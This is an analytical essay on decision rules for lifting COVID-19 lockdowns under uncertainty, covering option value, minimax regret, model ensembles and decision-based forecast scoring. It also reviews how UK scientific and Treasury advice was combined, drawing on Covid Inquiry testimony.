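The case for delay is strongest when something may arrive that makes infection much less dangerous. Van Wijnbergen (2022), in *Lockdowns as options*, compares a lockdown to a financial option that pays out only if an effective vaccine appears. In his simplest model, everyone who would die without a vaccine eventually dies under either policy, but fewer die early under lockdown. If a share a of the population survives until the vaccine date with a lockdown and a smaller share b without one, and the vaccine succeeds with probability π, the lockdown saves on average

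π(a − b)

of the population. If the vaccine fails, the lockdown has only postponed the deaths.

He then simulated an epidemic with an R of 3 and a possible vaccine after 320 days. Without restrictions, 97% of people had caught the virus by then, compared with 40% under repeated lockdowns. Even without a vaccine, the lockdowns reduced total deaths and delayed others. The vaccine option accounted for about 10% to nearly 80% of the total benefit, depending on the chance of success.

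The low end of that range relies on past vaccine trials, which imply a success rate of 2.7–3.8%. That rate is for a single vaccine, but many were in development in 2020. If 20 independent candidates each had a 3.8% chance, the probability that at least one would succeed is 54%. At a probability of 50%, the option makes up about three fifths of the benefit in van Wijnbergen's figures. The candidates weren't fully independent, since they could have failed for the same reason, but a government using the single-vaccine rate would still have greatly undervalued delay.

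The simulation compares lockdowns with doing nothing, and people in it take no precautions of their own. It also leaves out the economic cost of lockdown. It can't show whether another four weeks of lockdown are worthwhile, but it shows why the same four weeks are worth more when a vaccine is close.

### When learning favours a lighter lockdown

Gollier, an economist at the Toulouse School of Economics, found that uncertainty can also favour a lighter lockdown. Gollier (2020), in *Pandemic economics*, considers a government that wants to eliminate the virus at the lowest cost and chooses the share x of people to confine. If a confined infected person has a reproduction number of a and a free one b, he assumes that

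R = (ax + b(1 − x))(1 − x)

The last factor appears because only the people who aren't confined are available to catch the virus. A stricter lockdown costs more each day but ends sooner. If the government knows a and b, the cheapest policy is to confine a constant share of

x = √((b − 1)/(b − a))

until the virus is almost gone. With a at 0.5 and b at 1.5, this is 71%.

If b is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and the government will learn which after a few weeks, the best initial share falls to 66%. The government then raises it to 82% if b is 2, or can lift almost everything if b is 1. With a 90% chance that b is 1 and a 10% chance that it is 6, the average is still 1.5, but the best initial share is 61%. Gollier attributes the result to the curved relationships between confinement, R and the length of the epidemic, but admits that these alone don't explain why uncertainty reduces the best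 initial share rather than raising it. He proved the result only for small uncertainties and checked larger ones by calculation.

The model differs greatly from a real reopening. It leaves deaths out of the objective, on the grounds that they cost much less than the lockdown when a government is eliminating the virus, and it assumes no risk aversion. Its formula also makes lockdown extremely effective. Confining 71% of people lowers R to about 0.23, whereas Gollier cites an estimate of 0.8 for France at the end of its strict lockdown.

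His result still refutes the general claim that a government should be stricter whenever it expects to learn more. A summary of the paper, the Stockholm School of Economics' *Optimal dynamic confinement under uncertainty and learning*, adds that some kinds of learning clearly call for more suppression. Learning whether a vaccine will work is one example. If the government doesn't know how fast the virus spreads, it may be able to start with lighter restrictions and tighten them later, provided it notices rapid spread in time.

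### Rules that need no probability

The calculations so far need a probability of resurgence, and ministers may not have one they trust. They could instead use the worst-case rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Or they could choose the option that minimises their largest possible regret. Regret is how much more a choice costs than the best choice would have, given what happened. If the government lifts the lockdown and a resurgence follows, it loses £40 billion. Extending would have cost £8 billion, so its regret is £32 billion.

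The table applies both rules, and the expected-loss rule, to the earlier example. In the last row, the government waits two weeks for data that are right 80% of the time, then acts on them. This row averages over errors in the data because the example assumes their frequency is known. All figures are in billions of pounds.

| Choice | Cost without a resurgence | Cost with a resurgence | Expected cost at 10% | Expected cost at 30% | Largest regret |
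|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift now | 0 | 40 | 4 | 12 | 32 |
| Extend four weeks | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Wait two weeks | 4.8 | 15.2 | 5.84 | 7.92 | 7.2 |

If the probability is 10%, the three rules lead to different decisions. The government would lift the lockdown to minimise expected loss, extend it to limit the worst case, or wait to minimise the largest regret.

The last rule, which economists call minimax regret, has a built-in assumption about how likely a resurgence is. If the only choices are to lift or extend, it favours lifting only when extending would do more than half as much harm as a resurgence. Minimising expected loss gives the same answer if the probability of a resurgence is set at 50%. That is a strange assumption when forecasters can't agree on a number but all think a resurgence unlikely.

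The usual objection to the worst-case rule is that it always favours extension. In this example, it does so whenever a resurgence would cost more than four weeks of lockdown, however unlikely the resurgence is. Four weeks later, the government faces the same choice and extends again. After five extensions, each decided separately, it has spent £40 billion, as much as the resurgence would have cost.

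*Epidemic responses under uncertainty* models a planner who distrusts its own estimates. On balance the planner restricts more, because the deaths caused by underestimating the epidemic are permanent, while the losses from underestimating the economic harm of quarantine are more temporary. This helps if the first estimate of the virus's severity was too low. If it was too high, the planner starts with roughly the right policy but fails to relax it as the pandemic abates. Such caution is therefore easier to defend when a government imposes a lockdown than when it is deciding whether to end one.

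The rule does not always favour extending, because the worst case depends on which possibilities the government lists. If another month of lockdown could cause a wave of bankruptcies costing £60 billion, extending has the worse worst case and the rule favours lifting. People who apply the rule only to the epidemic assume that the economic damage will not be worse than expected. A government using the rule should list the dangers of both lifting and extending, and cross off those that new data have made implausible.

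### Opening some regions first

Manski (2020), an economist at Northwestern University, argues in *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* that policy should start from what is not known. He accuses both epidemiologists and economists of "incredible certitude", meaning exact predictions based on weak data and unsupported assumptions. He criticises Imperial College's Report 9 for recommending suppression after considering only the effects on health care. He also sees little reason to trust the lockdowns calculated to be best with epi-macro models.

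He and Francesca Molinari showed how little the data alone could establish by calculating the range of infection rates consistent with test results and a few cautious assumptions, such as that untested people were less likely to be infected than tested people. By 24 April 2020, between 0.4% and 52.5% of people in Illinois could have had the virus. The range was 1.7–61.8% for New York and 0.6–47.1% for Italy. A government could not have told from these ranges whether half its population might be immune or almost nobody. Other evidence, such as WHO's figures on past infection, narrowed the range. The criticism that forecasts conveyed too much certainty also applies more to Report 9 than to the forecast hubs, which required teams to state probabilities.

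Manski advises discarding any option that another one matches or beats in every plausible case, then choosing among the rest by a reasonable rule. No rule is best for every purpose. He mainly uses minimax regret, and he also suggests "adaptive diversification", in which different places follow different policies and the government shifts the balance between them as it learns.

The earlier example shows why this can work. Suppose the country consists of many similar regions and a fifth of them open. If reopening does not lead to a resurgence, keeping the other regions closed wastes £6.4 billion. If it does, the open regions lose £8 billion and lockdown costs the closed regions £6.4 billion. The total of £14.4 billion is £6.4 billion more than if all had stayed closed. The regret is therefore £6.4 billion in both cases, which is less than the largest regret for any choice in the table. Opening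 some regions also shows how people behave once restrictions end.

The calculation assumes that an outbreak stays in the region where it begins. If infected people travel, the regions still locked down bear some of the loss too. Residents who remain locked down for the sake of an experiment may also object, especially if their infection rates are low. Manski cautions that US states choose their policies for their own reasons rather than at random, so comparing them can mislead. He proposes that the federal government use incentives to encourage a useful mix of policies.

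### The same evidence, closures of 10 to 20 weeks

People who agree on the evidence can still reach very different decisions if they use different decision rules. Berger, Berger and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty and decision-making during a crisis*, illustrate this with a hypothetical decision about how long to close schools, using three models of how children spread the virus. If the virus behaves like influenza, children transmit it readily and the best closure lasts 20 weeks. If it behaves like earlier coronaviruses, closing schools does nothing and the best length is zero. In an intermediate model, the benefit of closure diminishes over time and the best length is 10 weeks.

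| Rule | How it treats the three models | Length of closure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Gives each an equal weight | 10 weeks |
| Smooth ambiguity | Gives equal weights, but penalises choices whose results differ greatly between models | 12 weeks |
| Multiple priors | Considers several sets of weights and uses the least favourable | 13 weeks |
| Worst case | Uses only the model with the worst outcome | 20 weeks |

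The multiple-priors rule is a compromise for someone who can rule out some probabilities but can't settle on one. Here the possible weights include equal weights and a set that gives no weight to the model in which closing schools does nothing. The worst-case rule doubles the closure compared with equal weights, even though there is no new evidence about children.

Berger and colleagues separate three kinds of uncertainty. Chance makes outcomes vary even if a model is right, experts disagree about which model to use, and all the models may be wrong. The four rules deal with the first two, but none protects a government from something every model leaves out. That problem is deliberately excluded from the example.

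They suggest that ministers reach a tentative decision by any route and then check whether some formal rule would justify it, rather than obey a formula. This check would expose the inconsistency of a minister who extends a lockdown because of the worst case but refuses to consider the worst case for schools. A minister could still pick whichever rule supports a decision already made, so a government should state its rule before it sees the projections.

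### Asking several teams the same question

Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, examined how models disagreed about a reopening decision. In spring 2020 they asked 16 research groups, with 17 models, when a typical US county of 100,000 people should reopen its nonessential workplaces if schools stayed closed throughout. Each group gave a full range of probabilities for every strategy. The groups then saw each other's anonymised results, discussed them with an independent facilitator, and submitted new ones.

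The discussion showed that some apparent scientific disagreements were misunderstandings. In the first round, the groups gave very different numbers of closed days even for the strategy that never reopened, because they had started counting on different dates. They also found that one proposed trigger, reopening when cases fell to 1% of their peak, was so strict that the county never met it in several models. The organisers raised the threshold to 5%.

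These are the combined results for the six months from 15 May 2020:

| Strategy | Median infections | Median days closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reopen at once | 48,100 | 0 |
| Reopen two weeks after the peak | About 26,000 | 96 |
| Reopen when cases fall below 5% of the peak | About 16,400 | 129 |
| Stay closed | 8,527 | 184 |

The models disagreed widely about the number of infections but mostly ranked the strategies in the same order. Shea and colleagues had not expected this agreement and consider it useful for decisions, but it is less informative than it seems because a longer closure leads to fewer infections in almost any model of transmission. A county has to know whether the reduction in infections justifies a longer closure, and that depends on the numbers the models disagreed about.

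As a rough estimate from the combined medians, moving from the two-week rule to the 5% rule prevents about 290 infections for each extra day of closure, and moving from the 5% rule to staying closed prevents about 140. No intermediate strategy avoided the trade-off between infections and days of closure, though the organisers had hoped that the 5% rule would be nearly as safe as staying closed.

Pooling the models also gave a better measure of risk, because most individual models captured less than half of the combined uncertainty. In a county with 200 hospital beds, the chance of running out was 34% with the two-week rule and 11% if workplaces stayed closed. Under the cost-loss rule, and counting only this danger, the 88 extra days of closure are worthwhile if they cost less than 23% of the harm from overwhelmed hospitals. The study measures economic cost only in days closed, so we can't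 tell from it whether the closure meets that condition.

Shea and colleagues compared the projections with deaths in 84 similar counties that kept stay-at-home orders. The median county had 48 deaths, against a projected 73, and the middle half of the counties had 27 to 71, within the projected range of 12 to 228. This supports the projection for staying closed but doesn't test the reopening strategies. Each round of projections took about a month, although a later US project produced repeat projections for Omicron just over two weeks apart. A government that reviews its lockdown every three weeks would need the teams and definitions in place beforehand.

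### Scoring forecasts by the decisions they improve

If forecasts are meant to improve decisions, researchers can score them by how well they do so. Before the pandemic, *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*, a study of Ebola in Sierra Leone, recommended judging models, whenever possible, by the quality of the decisions they lead to. *How decision makers can use quantitative approaches to guide outbreak responses* found limited evidence that forecasts had improved decisions in outbreaks.

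*Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues, 2023) sets out a general method for scoring forecasts. The evaluator first specifies the loss from each action under each outcome, then finds the action that would minimise the expected loss if the forecast were right. The forecast's score is the loss from that action under the outcome that occurs.

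The table shows the method's scores for three forecasts in the lockdown example, with a threshold of 20%, if lifting would lead to a resurgence. The last column gives an ordinary accuracy score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and 1.

| Forecast probability of a resurgence | Decision | Cost | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Lift | £40 billion | 0.72 |
| 25% | Extend | £8 billion | 0.56 |
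| 90% | Extend | £8 billion | 0.01 |

The 25% forecast is much closer in accuracy to the 15% forecast than to the 90% forecast, but for this decision it is exactly as good as the 90% forecast. A different threshold could change the ranking, so a forecast's value depends on the threshold its user applies.

Gerding and colleagues tried the method on a different problem, how to share scarce supplies between places. Suppose officials have ten units for two towns and, based on a forecast, send two to the first and eight to the second. The towns actually need one and ten. The second town is two units short, but a shortage of one was unavoidable with only ten units, so the forecast scores 1. A forecast that predicted twice as much need in both towns would lead to the same split and get the same score. When the researchers scored forecasts of US hospital admissions around the Omicron wave of January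 2022 this way, the ranking of the models could differ substantially from their ranking by the weighted interval score.

*When are predictions useful?* (Marshall, Parker and Gardner, 2024) uses a simpler method. It adapts the weighted interval score by adding a threshold that reflects the forecast's purpose. This doesn't require a full list of losses, but someone still has to choose the threshold, and the score doesn't measure the loss from a particular decision.

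Decisions about reopening are harder to score than decisions about sharing supplies. Gerding and colleagues assume that the action doesn't affect the outcome, which is reasonable for ventilators, since sending them to a town doesn't change how many people fall ill there. But lifting a lockdown does change the outcome being forecast. If the government extends the lockdown, nobody observes whether lifting it would have caused a resurgence, so the loss in the first row of the table stays unknown. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026) makes the related point that a model can forecast well and still be a poor guide to policy.

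Some researchers fill the gap with simulation. *EpiWorld* (2026) trains a model on weekly US state data for COVID-19 and influenza and uses it to test policies proposed with the help of a language model. It scores each policy by how much it reduces hospitalisations over eight weeks compared with the policy the state actually followed. But the system chooses its policies using the same simulated epidemic that scores them, so an error in the simulation could make a bad policy look good. The main score also leaves out the harm restrictions cause, so a government that relied on it alone would have little reason ever to reopen. A fairer test would use regions that reopened at different times, and researchers would record the forecasts and the harm each mistake would cause before anyone knew the results.

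## Who weighed the forecasts against the economic costs

The rules in the previous section work only if someone weighs the forecast against the economic cost before ministers decide. In Britain, ministers received the two kinds of evidence largely separately for most of 2020. SAGE sent them the scientists' view, including SPI-M-O's projections of infections and hospital admissions. The Treasury sent its economic analysis to the Chancellor, the finance minister, who took part in the government's decisions on restrictions. The public inquiry has since published sworn statements by officials on both the scientific and economic sides.

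### The Inquiry's findings on leaving lockdown

In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry reported on how the four UK governments made their main decisions. In its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, Hallett criticises how England eased the first lockdown and says none of the four governments had a plan for ending it. England lifted most of its restrictions on 4 July 2020, despite advice that this was high-risk and that infections could spread faster. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland eased more gradually, which the Inquiry thought gave them a better chance of avoiding further lockdowns or keeping them milder. None of the four prepared much for a second wave.

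Deaths in England stayed low that summer, so the July easing looked like a success at first. The lack of a plan mattered more in September, when infections were rising. The Inquiry concludes that a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in late September or early October could have shortened or possibly avoided England's November lockdown.

*Module 9, Individual Witness Statement of Clare Lombardelli* (Lombardelli, 2025) mentions a Treasury briefing to the Chancellor that September on how a circuit breaker might affect businesses. An estimate of this kind has to account for the lockdown that may follow if the government does nothing. Suppose a circuit breaker lasts two weeks, a four-week lockdown is certain to follow without it, and each week of either loses the same amount of output. The circuit breaker then saves output on average if it has a better than even chance of preventing the later lockdown,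 even without counting the lives saved. Economists need the epidemic projections to estimate that chance.

The full report by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) adds that scientific advisers did not always know what the government was trying to achieve. John Edmunds, a modeller at LSHTM, said SPI-M-O was slow to model lockdowns in detail in early March 2020 because he was not sure ministers would accept such radical measures. In Wales, the government scientist Robert Hoyle asked at his first meeting what the strategy was. He was told it was essentially to reduce harm, and he was never convinced it was any clearer than that. Some requests for advice were so vague that the scientists had to clarify them first, and others came with "almost impossible timescales".

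The goal "reduce harm" is of little use to a modeller, because a lockdown reduces some harms and causes others. If ministers want to keep hospitals within capacity, the modeller can report the chance that they will exceed it under each option. If ministers want the fewest deaths for a given loss of income, the modeller has to compare total deaths under each option, and someone else has to provide estimates of the lost income.

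SAGE's minutes gave ministers a single agreed view. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, estimated that reaching agreement took at most two extra days, and the Inquiry considers the delay worthwhile. But the minutes left out minority opinions and only occasionally stated how confident the scientists were. Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer, said that he and Patrick Vallance, the Chief Scientific Adviser, described the range of opinion to the prime minister in person. This helped only those who attended or were told what was said. Anyone applying a worst-case or minimax-regret rule needs that range, because the agreed view alone does not show how bad the outcome could be.

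### Separate analyses in 2020

Ben Warner, a physicist turned data scientist, worked for the prime minister's office at Number 10 from December 2019 to May 2021. Warner (2025), in *Second Witness Statement of Ben Warner (Module 9)*, recalls that Number 10 had no analysts when he arrived. On 17 April 2020 he wrote to a Treasury colleague about changing the restrictions, asking what the government should measure, how late the data would arrive, what earlier signal could be used instead, and whether the government could experiment by industry, region or group of people. He found no written reply but thinks the two of them probably talked.

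Later that month, the Imperial College modeller Neil Ferguson forwarded him work by Microsoft on relaxing the lockdown industry by industry. It included the idea of a contact "budget", a limited amount of contact that a country can allocate among its activities. Ferguson guessed that the Treasury was doing similar modelling. Warner infers that it was not, because the government used Microsoft's work in its social distancing framework of 9 May.

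Separate notes on leaving the first lockdown covered transport, schools, workplaces and other subjects, while a central team tried to assess the health, economic and social effects together. Warner thought an early data pack was unfit for a minister because it had unreadable graphs and judgements without evidence. He asked to see what the central team had requested from departments and what the departments had sent back, but he never received it. In June, an official leading the work was more positive about how well the health and economic analyses were being combined, but Warner thought the official's own evidence showed that they were still separate.

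The June 2020 review of the two-metre distancing rule did bring the two sides together, with Lombardelli on the same panel as Vallance and Whitty. Warner offered a rough calculation of how the risk would change at one metre, but he says the final decision was more qualitative. By September he was worried about a more basic problem, which was that the government did not know which restrictions were working because a national survey showed how many people had the virus but not where they had caught it. A joint model could not have solved this, because the modeller would have had to assume how much transmission took place in offices or restaurants.

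Warner does not think he saw any epi-macro modelling from a government department while he was at Number 10. Lombardelli says the Treasury built such models early in the pandemic and shared their results with the Chancellor from August 2020. Both accounts can be true, since results sent to the Chancellor did not necessarily reach the prime minister's advisers. The Economics Observatory's *How did Treasury policy-makers approach the economic response to Covid-19* questions the Treasury's decision not to use integrated models to make policy. Lombardelli says the Treasury's models did inform policy but could not determine specific measures.

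In June 2020 Warner suggested working with a team that had added an economic component to an epidemic model, hoping to find activities that could expand a lot with little effect on the epidemic. But he also warns against trusting such models too much, because they combine two fields in which forecasting is already difficult, and nobody knows how uncertain the combined result is. The two views are compatible if ministers use such a model to find options worth examining rather than to set the date of reopening.

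### No single price for a lockdown

Lombardelli told the Inquiry in November 2023 that "there was no estimated cost of a lockdown" (Civil Service World, *Science adviser sounded alarm over Treasury modelling, Covid Inquiry told*). She meant that nobody knew what would have happened without a lockdown, not that the Treasury had no analysis.

Her 2025 statement gives two further reasons. The Treasury could not reliably separate the effects of voluntary caution from those of the restrictions in real time, and new variants and unexpected changes in behaviour kept undermining the models' assumptions.

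Early analysis by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) suggested that voluntary caution and compulsory restrictions might have economic effects of similar size. The Treasury used this as a working assumption, with warnings about the uncertainty, because it had no clear evidence to the contrary.

The assumption makes a large difference. If output is £10 billion a week below normal, an equal split attributes £5 billion of that to the restrictions. In the comparison of Denmark and Sweden, the shutdown accounted for about a seventh of the fall in spending, which would make the figure about £1.4 billion. That study and the one across US state borders both appeared in 2020, so there was some evidence against an equal split that year. But it covered only the first months of the pandemic, and an equal split may have been more accurate later.

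Lombardelli's reasons are convincing for the total cost of a lockdown but weaker for the cost of keeping one restriction until the next review. Benford says the Treasury could generally estimate the economic effect of a proposed change, and that it was harder to judge how the virus would spread. The Treasury could have given ministers a range for the effect of each step, stating the share it assumed was due to voluntary caution, without estimating the cost of the whole lockdown.

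### Joint analysis from November 2020

In October 2020, Robert Harrison became head of analysis at the Covid-19 Taskforce, which coordinated the government's response. He had worked in national security, where the Joint Intelligence Committee agrees on what the evidence shows before ministers discuss what to do. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that he was surprised to find no equivalent for domestic policy. Departments could interpret the same evidence differently, and ministers had to work out whose analysis was right while also taking the decision.

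Harrison asked his team to summarise its key judgements on a single page, state its confidence in them and leave out policy recommendations. Other officials would then write the options for ministers. In November he set up a Heads of Analysis group that brought together the Treasury, the Office for National Statistics, the health department and scientific advisers, usually weekly. Analysts presented their conclusions and invited the others to show why they were wrong. The change took time, partly because the second lockdown began within weeks of his arrival and many analysts saw themselves as serving their policy colleagues rather than challenging them.

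Benford, who represented the Treasury in the group, remembers a wide range of views at first. He heard second-hand that a member of the modelling committee had advised the Office for Budget Responsibility in January 2021 that lifting any restriction before September would be unsafe. Following that advice would have meant keeping schools closed for another six months. Benford says the differences narrowed considerably as the group exchanged evidence. He calls the resulting roadmap "an exemplar" of departments working together and of analysis driving policy. He also says the Treasury pushed for "data not dates" and for a focus on hospital occupancy instead of cases.

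The Treasury cited his praise in its closing statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), but both he and the Treasury had taken part in the work they were judging. None of the roadmap's four tests concerned the economy, so the economic evidence affected the order in which restrictions ended more than whether each step went ahead. Vaccines also made the decision easier than it had been in 2020. These factors make it hard to tell how much the joint analysis improved the result.

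Treasury officials and the Taskforce helped the government ask better questions. They worked together on the request to SPI-M-O for projections under different paths for lifting restrictions as vaccination proceeded, so the modellers no longer had to guess which policies ministers might accept, as Edmunds had done in March 2020.

### The dispute over a simple model

Analysts across government also had access to a very basic epidemic model from the Joint Biosecurity Centre, a government unit that tracked outbreaks. They could change its assumptions about the current spread of the virus or future restrictions and see how the projected infections changed. Officials called it the "toy model", and the Treasury's use of it caused a dispute in January 2021.

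Angela McLean, then the deputy chief scientific adviser, wrote to Warner on 25 January that Treasury officials had changed a model after she had checked it, and that she did not know how they had changed it. Civil Service World reports that she would not endorse anything the Treasury said about infectious disease modelling. She doubted that its officials could alter even a simple model, because they had missed "egregious errors" in other material. Warner forwarded her message to Philip Duffy, a senior Treasury official, and said he feared that the Chancellor would receive incorrect or misleading advice. Duffy replied that nobody was trying to mislead anyone. Lombardelli told the Inquiry that she had not known about the exchange.

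Benford says officials used the toy model largely for thought experiments and did not base policy on it. He recalls a meeting in December 2020 or January 2021 where some people objected to using it over long periods. He thinks the discussion was useful because it led to a well-specified request for the more sophisticated models.

He also recalls that in January and February 2021, cases were clearly falling but the modellers' estimate of R lagged behind. The Treasury challenged the estimate, and the group agreed on a more up-to-date one. Suppose R is really 0.8, but the modellers start from 1.0, and the generation interval is five days. After four weeks, the model projects about three and a half times as many daily infections as actually occur, which makes reopening look much more dangerous than it is. When infections start to rise, the same lag makes reopening look safer than it is.

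McLean objected that someone had altered a model she had approved. Benford's account doesn't resolve her complaint, because a thought experiment can mislead if the model is faulty. Nor does Duffy's assurance, because honest officials can still make mistakes. But Benford's example does show that economists could improve the epidemic modelling by questioning its inputs, without altering a scientist's model. If they had recorded every change and asked McLean to check the new version, she could have judged it for herself.

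There was also little difference between a thought experiment and advice. When Omicron emerged in December 2021, Treasury officials used the toy model again while Benford was on leave. They sent the Chancellor provisional conclusions to help assess what might be needed to avoid overwhelming the NHS, and warned that the uncertainty was huge. They switched to SPI-M-O's modelling as soon as it was available. A rough early result may be better than none in an emergency, but it can influence a minister whether or not officials call it advice.

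### Published projections, unpublished costs

The government published SAGE's advice from 29 May 2020 (UK Government, 2026), so outsiders could examine the scientists' assumptions and point out errors. They could rarely do the same for the economic evidence. According to a report on the Treasury's role in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's documents, the government published very little of its economic and social evidence, particularly before 2021. The Treasury shared almost none of its analysis outside government, even with experts it trusted.

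Vallance had the same complaint from inside government. In October 2021 he wrote in his private notes that the Treasury was putting the cost of "Plan B", a set of reserve measures for the winter, at £18 billion. The Independent reported that he called this "pure dogma". He later told the Inquiry that he had probably written the note late at night in frustration, but that it had been difficult to know what modelling was behind the Treasury's claims.

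A figure like £18 billion is hard to use without knowing its assumptions. If avoiding a death is worth £2 million, measures that cost £18 billion have to prevent 9,000 deaths to be worthwhile. If people would have cut their spending by £9 billion anyway because of the virus, the measures cost only £9 billion and have to prevent 4,500 deaths. Without the assumptions, a scientist who disagreed with the Treasury could not tell whether the dispute was about the measures, the period they covered or how people would have behaved without them.

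The public saw projections of deaths without comparable estimates of lost income, so people who had lost work could reasonably suspect that nobody had counted their losses. Within government, unpublished economic estimates could instead carry too much weight because no outside expert had tested them. The report on the Treasury concludes that the lack of transparency made it harder to combine the evidence and may have made it harder to convince the public of the merits of restrictions.

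Lombardelli replies that the Treasury shared its analysis freely within government. She accepts that publishing more might have improved the modelling, but says that preparing the material and handling the responses would have left officials less time for analysis and briefing ministers. She also points out that the Bank of England and the Office for Budget Responsibility already examine Britain's economy. Benford adds that some Treasury analysis was highly market-sensitive.

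These are good reasons to delay or withhold some documents, but they hardly apply to a ranking of restrictions by their cost and effect on transmission. With the spring 2021 Budget, the Treasury did publish its estimates of how different regional restrictions affected the economy, which it had shared within government over the winter.

In January 2021, Treasury officials also proposed a council of outside economists to advise the Chancellor. He agreed to the structure, but Number 10 stopped engaging with the plan in May and the council never formed. Its members would have discussed economic questions without having to write papers or recommend policies, so it would not have been an economic equivalent of SAGE.

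### Norway's joint assessments

In spring 2020, Norway's Directorate of Health asked an expert group led by Steinar Holden, an economist at the University of Oslo, to assess the costs and benefits of infection control for society as a whole. The group published its first report that April and others later in the pandemic. Readers who doubted the case for a restriction could find both its assumed effect on infections and its assumed economic cost in these reports.

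Economists and epidemiologists who write a joint report may settle on the same mistaken assumption, and their shared recommendation can hide how much income they think is worth giving up to prevent a death. Harrison's rule of keeping recommendations out of the analysis would help with the second problem, because ministers would then have to make that judgement themselves.

Norway's joint assessments let outsiders check both the forecasts and the estimates of economic costs. This is a stronger argument for its approach than its death rate. Norway had far fewer deaths per person than Britain in 2020, but it is also much less densely populated and had locked down before the group first reported, so the difference does not show that the joint assessments led to better decisions.

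### What the government has accepted

The Inquiry recommends that in a national emergency the UK's governments routinely publish economic and social advice, as well as scientific advice and the minutes of expert groups. The governments could withhold material for good reasons, such as national security or commercial confidentiality. When the report came out, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, acknowledged its finding that the advice had lacked "proper economic and social modelling" (Hansard, 2025).

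In March 2026 the UK Government said it broadly agreed with the Inquiry's recommendations. The part of its reply about publication deals mostly with guidance for the public and with SAGE, whose papers and minutes the government will publish "as and when appropriate". The government has also revised its crisis handbook to explain how officials should consider technical advice, including on economic factors, and it promises to keep reviewing who is responsible for publishing such advice. But it has not specifically committed to publishing the Treasury's analysis, and its reply leaves future governments free to withhold advice if they think publication could do harm.

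The government made firmer changes to how it takes decisions in a crisis. The handbook now recommends two Cabinet committees, one for strategy and one for operations, and sets out principles for running a taskforce in a long emergency. This guidance could save the months it took to build the Covid-19 Taskforce. Ministers would still need someone in the taskforce to reconcile the departments' analyses before the meeting, as Harrison's group did.

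The government reports its progress on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's recommendations through a public dashboard, which it updated on 27 November 2026 (Cabinet Office, *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations*, 2025). The Inquiry finished hearing evidence on the economic response in December 2025 but has not yet published its findings on it. Its seventh report, released on 19 November, covers testing, contact tracing and isolation (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2026).
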